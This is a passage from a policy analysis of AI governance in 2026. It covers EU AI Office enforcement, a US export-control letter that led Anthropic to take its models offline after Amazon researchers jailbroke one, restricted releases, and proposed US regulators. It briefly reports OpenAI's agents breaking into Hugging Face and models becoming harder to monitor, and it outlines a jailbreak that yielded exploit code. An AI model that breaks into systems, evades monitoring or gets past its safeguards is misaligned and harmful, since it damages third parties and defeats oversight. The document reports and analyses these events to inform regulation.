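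Where national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the judge can check that it is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but cannot ask for the AI Office's case file or question whether the inspection is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on whether the inspection was lawful, and it can also cancel, lower or raise a fine.

National authorities can still ask the AI Office to act. If a Belgian authority suspects that a company's chatbot breaks the rules, it can send the AI Office its reasons and evidence. Within four months, the AI Office must either announce that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. The company may have replaced the model by then. The Belgian authority cannot open its own case or put the question to a vote.

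### The argument from unready governments

Taylor Wessing, a law firm, calls the AI Office's new role a lesson from the GDPR, whose one-stop shop caused resentment by leaving a few countries, such as Ireland, to regulate technology giants for everyone. The other argument for centralising was that many governments had not appointed anyone to enforce the AI rules.

The AI Act gave the 27 governments until 2 August 2025 to name their supervisors. A month later, seven had done so, according to ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025). In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points, through which requests to the AI Office must pass, had eight entries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *Ευρώπη* (2026), reported in November that 16 governments had still not met the requirement. Ten had made only provisional choices, and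 Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had made none.

If supervision of ChatGPT had depended on these national authorities, OpenAI might have faced questions in Spain but not in Austria. A single office also means that 27 countries don't each have to hire the same scarce experts. But the Omnibus centralised only the cases involving the richest and most visible companies, and left the rest to governments that weren't ready. An Austrian hospital that uses an AI tool, or a Hungarian start-up that builds one, is still the responsibility of a national authority that did not exist in November.

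Lawmakers postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and gave as one reason that governments had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce them. Those requirements now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Until then, the AI Office's exclusive authority over finished systems mainly covers bans on certain uses and duties such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

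Estonia shows how a central authority can appeal to governments that have fallen behind on AI supervision. When the Commission criticised the delay, the justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, said the necessary decisions could come after the next election and that a central EU authority would be the best solution anyway, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. Her proposal may be sound, since a full team of AI inspectors is expensive for a country of 1.4 million people, but it would also relieve her government of a duty it has not met.

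### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Makers of these models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. Makers of the most advanced ones must also reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including loss of control. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

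The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, adds that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

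By November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December. The AI Office and national authorities share enforcement, and companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. On the same day, the Commission used its DSA powers to ask Google, Apple and Meta whether their services offered or spread such apps (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). A central authority had an advantage here because one institution could approach the makers of the apps under one law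 and the platforms that distribute them under another.

As of early December, the AI Office's only known enforcement was asking questions. It had announced no fines and no orders to restrict a model. Four months is too short to judge it, since Ireland took two years to issue its first fine against a large technology company, but the AI Office has shown that it can start asking questions quickly.

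### Staff, pressure and promotion

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The companies whose models it evaluates have thousands. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, has said enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

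The Omnibus provides for adequate resources for the AI Office, but only within the limits of the EU's budget. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office can recover its costs when it establishes that a company broke the rules. That money arrives after a successful case, so it can't pay for the experts needed to start one.

With so few staff, the AI Office has to rely on what companies declare about themselves. In November, The Future Society and other groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check those claims, including how much computing power a company has used and how its models scored in tests. The Commission has begun building that capacity. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German report, describes secure test environments where the Commission wants to examine the most advanced models itself.

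Political pressure is harder to measure, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times report, based on more than 20 interviews, that fears about competitiveness had slowed the AI Act. Von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, given the possible consequences if other countries did not follow. The GDPR requires national data protection authorities to be completely independent of their governments. The AI Office has no such protection because it is a department of the Commission and works for the commissioners who are weighing those consequences.

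The Commission also promotes AI. The AI Office may run a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised programme that helps companies develop and test new products, for the systems that it alone polices. In November, it reported to the AI Act's advisory forum on its enforcement and innovation work in the same session. Fortune (2026) describes the new enforcement team as part of a "tech sovereignty" strategy that combines regulation with record investment in AI infrastructure.

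The Commission's incentives differ from those of the American offshore drilling bureau, which collected royalties from the companies it inspected. The Commission wants European AI to catch up, and most frontier developers are American, so its interest in growth could make it too strict with OpenAI and too lenient with a European developer such as Mistral. Outsiders would struggle to tell either bias from ordinary judgement about which risks matter most.

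When the Commission proposed the Omnibus, data protection authorities raised a different concern, that the AI Office might interfere with the independent supervision of AI that EU institutions use. Lawmakers addressed this in the final text by leaving those systems to the European Data Protection Supervisor, so the Commission does not supervise its own use of AI.

### What each test gained and lost

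Detection has improved most for incidents at the largest companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their models' break-ins before they became public, according to Euronext. Makers of high-risk systems that the AI Office oversees will have to report serious incidents directly to it, and it must pass the reports on to a national authority. Employees can anonymously send it reports and answer follow-up questions. These channels still depend on a company or one of its employees coming forward.

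Anyone can use the AI Office's complaint tool, but they have to identify themselves, and the tool does not accept complaints about breaches of the rules for general-purpose models. Companies that build on someone else's model can make those complaints through a separate channel. A researcher who suspects that a developer has hidden a model's dangerous ability cannot report it through either channel. A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the AI Office to a risky model.

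A single office could in principle combine what it learns under different laws, but the Omnibus limits this. The Commission may use information gathered under the AI Act in a DSA case, or the reverse, only if the company agrees. If the staff who enforce the DSA learned that ChatGPT had given teenagers dangerous advice, and the AI Office held test results that explained why, neither team could use the other's evidence in its own case without OpenAI's consent. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, recommends that the two teams at least connect their risk assessments. The consent requirement protects companies from having answers they gave under one law used against them under another, but it also removes part of the reason for having one supervisor.

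Companies now have to answer questions from the AI Office, which, unlike an embedded assessor, can insist on a response. A company that gives it incorrect or misleading information risks a fine. But the companies' explanations stay private, and the Commission did not name the developers it had questioned about safety. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and binding promises concerning AI systems, but if it declines to open a case, it has to give its reasons only to the national authority that asked.

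Central enforcement has stopped companies from choosing a lenient host country and backed the rules with large fines. It is uncertain whether those fines could apply to the year's most serious incident, the attack on Hugging Face. The New York Times found its legal status unclear because the AI Act generally exempts tests before a model's release. Stix and colleagues thought in 2025 that regulators could interpret most such laws to cover models that only the company uses, and the AI Office may have to defend that interpretation before the Court of Justice. If it loses, the Act would still not cover conduct inside the laboratories, whoever enforces it.

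Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects the AI Office to issue more orders than large fines in its first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system until its maker can prove it is safe could hurt more than a fine. The Commission says it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Such an order would reverse a release across 27 countries at once, except for copies people had already downloaded, which no national authority could do.

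A regulator's order can also lose its effect while it is still being disputed. In May 2023 Ireland's regulator told Meta to stop sending European users' data to the United States within five months. In July the European Commission, which wanted trade to continue, approved a new agreement on data transfers, so Meta never had to stop. The Commission now also supervises the largest AI companies.

When the Irish regulator wrote a lenient decision, the other authorities could vote to change it, and a complainant it ignored could take it to court. A national authority that thinks the AI Office is too lenient may have to wait up to four months for the office to give its reasons. A government or the European Parliament could then ask the Court of Justice to rule that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. Such a case would be hard to win, because under the Omnibus the AI Office "may" open an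 investigation but does not have to.

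## What happened when one government decided which AI models could be released?

The United States has no law comparable to the EU's AI Act, but in June 2026 a Commerce Department letter led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for every customer. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes this as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI. Over the next two months, officials approved the first customers for OpenAI's next model and wrote a review process that they declined to publish.

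### A voluntary review

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so capable at hacking that the company held it back from wide release. Officials then began planning how the government could examine such models before release. A draft executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model for this, but President Trump abruptly decided not to sign it, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

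On 2 June he signed an order with a shorter review, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director would decide, using classified tests of hacking ability. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", and could work with officials to choose them.

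Trump's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing one. Companies had no way to hold the government to this assurance, because another clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government in court. The order also left departments with their existing powers, and the Commerce Department used some of them ten days later.

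### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling an attack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

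Three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. The law firm Spencer Fane estimates in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called this the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

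The government did not publish Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, but reporters obtained copies. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report.

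Anthropic learned by word of mouth that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which resells Anthropic's models and builds its own, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to the administration, Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

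Anthropic's engineers then met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and to its foreign staff, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that the detailed terms are secret and that the letter doesn't guarantee Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal.

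### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. They also cover some transfers inside the country. If an engineer in Ohio hands controlled chip designs to a Canadian colleague, the law can treat this as an export to Canada. The department can also tell a company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that a particular sale needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has done this fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

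Lutnick claimed two powers. The first comes from a 2018 law that lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

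In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown gives several reasons to doubt that export law covers remote access to AI models. Someone who types a question into Claude gets an answer but never receives the model. The department had itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Members of Congress had also proposed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that they thought the department lacked the power to regulate it.

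The letter was also unusually broad. The rule on military intelligence is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign national, so a Canadian nurse using Fable 5 to plan her shifts needed a licence just as a Russian officer did.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, also questioned the procedure. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, they asked whether the department had followed the steps that the 2018 law requires before it controls an emerging technology, which include consulting other agencies and notifying the public (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

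Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the letter. Lutnick withdrew the controls 18 days after imposing them, so the court may never need to decide whether they were lawful. If it doesn't, the department could make the same claim against another company.

### Was switching the models off justified?

The case for acting quickly rests on the abilities that Fable's safeguards were meant to block. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, the less restricted version, finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anthropic admitted at launch that someone would probably find a way past all of Fable's safeguards eventually. An official who heard that Amazon had got past one of them couldn't be sure how much further the method would go, and waiting for a hearing might have given a foreign intelligence service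 weeks to find out.

The government also had a quick remedy because Anthropic ran the model centrally instead of publishing its trained parameters. But Anthropic got a chance to reply only after its models were off, whereas companies in the European Commission's slower cases can reply before a decision.

The intervention had some benefits. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity. It also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards.

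The main argument against the shutdown is that Amazon's technique seems to have revealed very little. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, switching off Fable did not keep this ability from Chinese intelligence. More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions.

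Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing office, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler named CAISI when a member of Congress asked who had assessed the risk. The government has not published an assessment that contradicts Anthropic's, so the available evidence supports a pause of a day or two to compare results much better than one of 18 days.

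The shutdown also hurt people it was meant to protect. Without warning, security teams lost the models they use to find and repair flaws before attackers do. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so Fable 5 was somewhat less useful when it returned.

Better preparation might have prevented the clash. President Biden's 2023 order had required companies to share safety test results with the government, including how easily users could get past safeguards, but Trump scrapped that requirement. In June the government and the companies had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. One person familiar with the events told Axios that a common standard might have made the export controls unnecessary (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*). Anthropic's proposed scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing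 tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it needs and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion.

### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI showed officials its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month before its planned launch. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to restrict the model to a small group of partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its release.

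The next day, about 20 government-approved companies received access. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might have to release the model in stages, but not that officials would approve each customer. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and defenders.

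CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The public could use GPT 5.6 two days later. A White House official disputed that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rested entirely with the companies.

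The official was right about the law, since OpenAI could legally have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But OpenAI had just seen the government cut off a rival's models in one evening. In July, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

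A request is also harder to challenge than an order. Legion LegalTech could at least ask a judge to compare Lutnick's letter with the law it cited. A small security firm that lost a contract because it could not use GPT-5.6 for those 13 days would have no government decision to appeal, because OpenAI had agreed to wait.

Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later called the talks productive and said the company had made many changes during them. Those changes may well have made the released model safer, but a company that expects to need the government's goodwill again also has little reason to complain in public.

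### A framework the public cannot read

On 4 August officials showed the finished framework to a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, and said they would not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Most of what outsiders know comes from people at those briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. During the review, the company must store the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does. Officials from several parts of the government carry out the review, so no single office is responsible for the result.

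The framework exempts open-weight models, though officials told companies that they might include these models later, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. As of August, the government reviewed only releases that it could undo with a letter, even though an open-weight release cannot be undone at all.

The exemption has some justification. The framework depends on companies that want to stay on good terms with Washington, and Chinese developers don't. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, says the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the administration fears control by a few closed AI companies more than it fears Chinese competition. Customers could also fall back on open-weight models if the government switches off a closed model again. But these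 points don't explain why American developers of open-weight models should skip the review, since they could cooperate as easily as OpenAI.

Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying they expected to keep revising the document. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, accepted that the government might need to keep its tests secret but saw no good reason to hide how the programme worked. Export controls already make this distinction. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that for decades the government kept its methods classified but published the encryption key length that triggered a review. A start-up could tell from the published number whether the rule applied to it.

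Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports fears that AI start-ups that weren't at the August meeting will not volunteer for a review they know so little about. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The largest companies thus helped write rules that their smaller competitors could not read. More than a month later, the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

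At the end of September, Trump turned to what he called "self-policing". Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page promise to monitor their models and submit to outside auditors and committees of their own boards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to try to have the board committees meet by the end of January. The accord left in place the powers Lutnick had used in June.

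### Licensing in all but name

Two think tanks that seldom agree on regulation reached similar conclusions. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the administration's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single step did. The administration set the standards, chose who got early access and decided when the public could have the models, all without clear authority from Congress.

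Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, says in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that the result may be worse than an "FDA for AI", an equivalent of the agency that approves medicines in the United States. The FDA can be slow and political, but it must decide on technical grounds, give public reasons and let companies appeal. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate in private over a problem another company had reported. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the administration's approach as a "shadow AI policy" made one company at a time.

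"Licensing" describes the situation of frontier companies better than that of the rest of the industry. Developers of ordinary models can still release them without contacting the US government, but Anthropic and OpenAI cannot safely do so. Google also gave the government one of its models before releasing it in July.

Both think tanks worry that a president could use this power against opponents. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. There is no sign that this has happened. But De Mooy found that roughly 100 organisations had early access to restricted models under criteria the government had not published, so outsiders would struggle to spot favouritism.

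Few of these critics think the government should stand aside completely. The Center for American Progress acknowledges that another administration might have done the same to Mythos, and De Mooy thinks it reasonable to review powerful models before release. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law. Several bills before Congress would create such a process.

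### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Some observers suspected that the June letter was part of an earlier dispute. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of military work.

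Courts have reached conflicting conclusions. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

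The Pentagon treated Anthropic's continuing control over its models as a danger, while the Commerce Department relied on that control to get the models switched off. Each position makes sense alone; a general, for example, may not want a supplier who can change the software during a war. But a company can't satisfy both departments, whether it keeps control or gives it up.

It is plausible but unproven that the June letter was also retaliation. No other company is known to have received such a letter, although Anthropic found that rival models could do what Amazon had shown. But the complaint came from Amazon, and OpenAI faced restrictions two weeks later without having had such a quarrel with the Pentagon. Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publicly explaining the threat and whether other models posed it too.

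The court rulings came six and seven months after the designation, while the June controls lasted 18 days. A government that quickly lifts a restriction in exchange for promises may never have to defend it in court.

### How the episode scores on the four tests

| Test | Companies answering to the government | The government answering to others |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Fairly good, but dependent on a competitor's tip | Partial, through leaks and company statements |
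| Explanation | Strong, with almost daily meetings | Weak, with few reasons given to Congress or the public |
| Sanction | Strong and immediate | No known consequences so far |
| Reversal | Within hours for models the company runs, impossible for open-weight ones | At the government's discretion |

Amazon found the jailbreak after Anthropic, two governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses. This is a good example of how an extra tester can catch what others miss, although Amazon also sells models that compete with Anthropic's. The government's own capacity is limited. CAISI's operating budget is $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million a year for its work under Trump's AI plan. The August framework also left out a public standard for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks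 public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), even though the attack on Hugging Face had become known only weeks earlier.

Outsiders learned what the government had done mainly because hundreds of millions of people lost a product and Anthropic said why. A less disruptive instruction might have stayed hidden. If officials had asked a company to change how its model answered questions about the president, and the company had agreed, users could have noticed only that the answers were different. De Mooy also reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

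Congress asked good questions but could not make officials answer fully. The four representatives asked what tests the letter was based on, whether the department had tested other companies' models the same way, and who would decide when Fable could return. The last question was fair because the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency and two White House offices all had a part in the new policy. At the July hearing, Kessler said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation, not a phone call, but he would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

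The hearing was about funding, which gives Congress some power to impose consequences. Kessler's bureau wanted to increase its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. Keith Self, a Republican from Texas, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. A committee could make part of the increase depend on the bureau publishing its reasons for any future letter to an AI company.

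Customers have even less protection. They received no notice of the June letter and had no say in the terms on which Fable returned. Spencer Fane advises companies to specify in contracts who bears the loss if a government makes a model unavailable, and to consider requiring suppliers to show they can switch to another model.

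## Should the United States have one AI regulator?

Many critics of the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic wanted Congress to replace private bargaining with a process set out in law. The candidates to run that process range from a new cabinet department to a private standards board. On 29 June 2026, the day before Lutnick withdrew his controls, the Supreme Court all but ruled out the traditional American choice, an independent agency whose heads the president can't dismiss at will.

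### The president's power to dismiss

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, was a typical independent agency. It had five commissioners, no more than three from one party, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats without alleging any of these grounds, and one of the two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

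In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with the president and overturned a 1935 precedent. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives executive power to one person partly so that voters know whom to blame. In his view, officials answer to the president, who answers to the people, and an official the president cannot dismiss breaks that chain of accountability. Roberts added that agencies free of the president often become more subservient to Congress instead.

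Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in her dissent that the Constitution also values continuity and impartiality. Presidents already influenced the FTC by naming its chair and shaping its budget, and they could dismiss a commissioner who did the job badly. She thought the limit on dismissal kept presidents from using agencies to punish enemies or reward allies. Without it, other safeguards fail too, such as the rule that reserves seats for the other party, because the president can empty those seats. The FTC had only two commissioners left.

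Roberts's argument works best when voters can see what the president did. A voter who disliked the delay to GPT-5.6 could not easily tell whom to blame, because the White House said the decision had been OpenAI's. An election also covers many issues at once, and a second-term president cannot run again. On a multi-member commission, a commissioner from the other party could read the same files as her colleagues and publish her objections within weeks.

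The ruling also weakens the case for dividing federal oversight among several agencies, because one president can now dismiss the heads of nearly all of them. The main exception is the Federal Reserve, whose independence the court recognised in another case the same day, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026).

Another exception may be possible. Roberts distinguished the power to sue and punish from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress do its work. Congress might therefore still be able to protect the head of a body that only investigated AI accidents and published its findings, much as Canada separated crash investigators from the department that licensed airlines. This is uncertain, because Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical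 disasters, among the agencies whose independence is now at risk.

Courts can still overturn a regulator's decision that is arbitrary or breaks the law, but they are much less help when a regulator does nothing. For example, a critic's company could sue if a president told an AI regulator to fine it, but probably nobody could make the regulator continue a case against a donor's company if the president told it to drop the case.

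### A commission, an agency or a department

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2026) proposes a commission with five members, because a group deliberates more than one person in charge and brings in more points of view. The commission could investigate companies, make rules, demand regular reports, impose fines and issue emergency orders, mostly subject to court review. Sunstein leaves open whether it should also license models and whether AI companies should fund it.

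Sunstein would like to protect the commissioners from political pressure but thinks Congress probably no longer has the power to do so. A president could instead publicly promise to dismiss them only for good cause. No court would enforce that promise, so it would protect them only as long as breaking it would embarrass the president.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want a new expert agency that would promote competition and protect personal data as well as require safety tests. AI companies train models on data from the web and from data brokers, rent cloud computers from the largest technology firms, and reach customers through those firms' search engines and app stores. Congress has never passed laws suited to those markets.

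A single AI regulator could notice that a cloud company was pressuring an AI developer, which a safety inspector might ignore. But a regulator with many jobs can neglect one, as Britain's Financial Services Authority neglected its supervision of the bank Northern Rock. A single regulator's aims could also conflict if its competition staff wanted many companies to have access to a powerful model and its safety staff wanted very few to have it.

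Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause until a new cabinet agency is in place, and John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, wants an office that could block a model's release. Presidents could always dismiss cabinet secretaries, so the Slaughter ruling does not weaken Sanders's plan. But it makes his department more like Sunstein's commission, since the president could dismiss the head of either. The main remaining difference is that five commissioners are harder to persuade quietly than one secretary, provided the president fills all five seats.

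### An industry body

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, who pay for it. In the summer Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an equivalent for AI. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. The Treasury favours a version that would report to one of its own officials.

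An industry body could pay experts more than the civil service does, which matters when so few people can judge a frontier model's safety tests. But Ramzanali and Lenhart note that FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission approves and supervises its work. An AI version would have almost no law to enforce. They also cite Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, which sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with those laws and that supervision.

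The two industries also differ in structure. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so it can offend any one of them without much risk to itself. Three or four companies would probably provide most of an AI body's money and many of its experts. If the body fined one of them, it would be punishing a large part of its own membership.

### Private assessors with a government licence

The most detailed proposal in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who introduced it in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create no new agency. Instead the Commerce Department would license private organisations to assess the largest developers, which would choose and pay their own assessors. The bill puts developers in three tiers:

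| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large frontier | Has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months |

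An assessor could see unredacted records, question staff and examine models used only inside the company. It would send its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The company would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days, and the department could review redactions that officials thought too broad. The embedded assessors now at Anthropic and OpenAI have no such legal rights.

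The weak point is that a developer could choose the most lenient assessor. Chinese cities bought influence over their pollution monitors even though they could not choose them. The FRONTIER Act requires assessors to show that they are independent of the AI industry, but leaves most of the details to the Commerce Department. Congress could remove much of the problem by having the department assign assessors and pay them from a fund that all developers pay into.

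The department would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the assessor had warned of the problem. That would give assessors a reason to be strict, but catastrophes are so rare that a careless assessor could work for years without being found out. The bill would also protect assessors from lawsuits over catastrophes, except when their wilful misconduct killed or seriously injured someone.

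Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this system of independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early. As introduced, the bill would require a company to explain how it will respond to an assessor's recommendations. Later regulations would determine when the company must carry them out.

### What the bill would have changed in June

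The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

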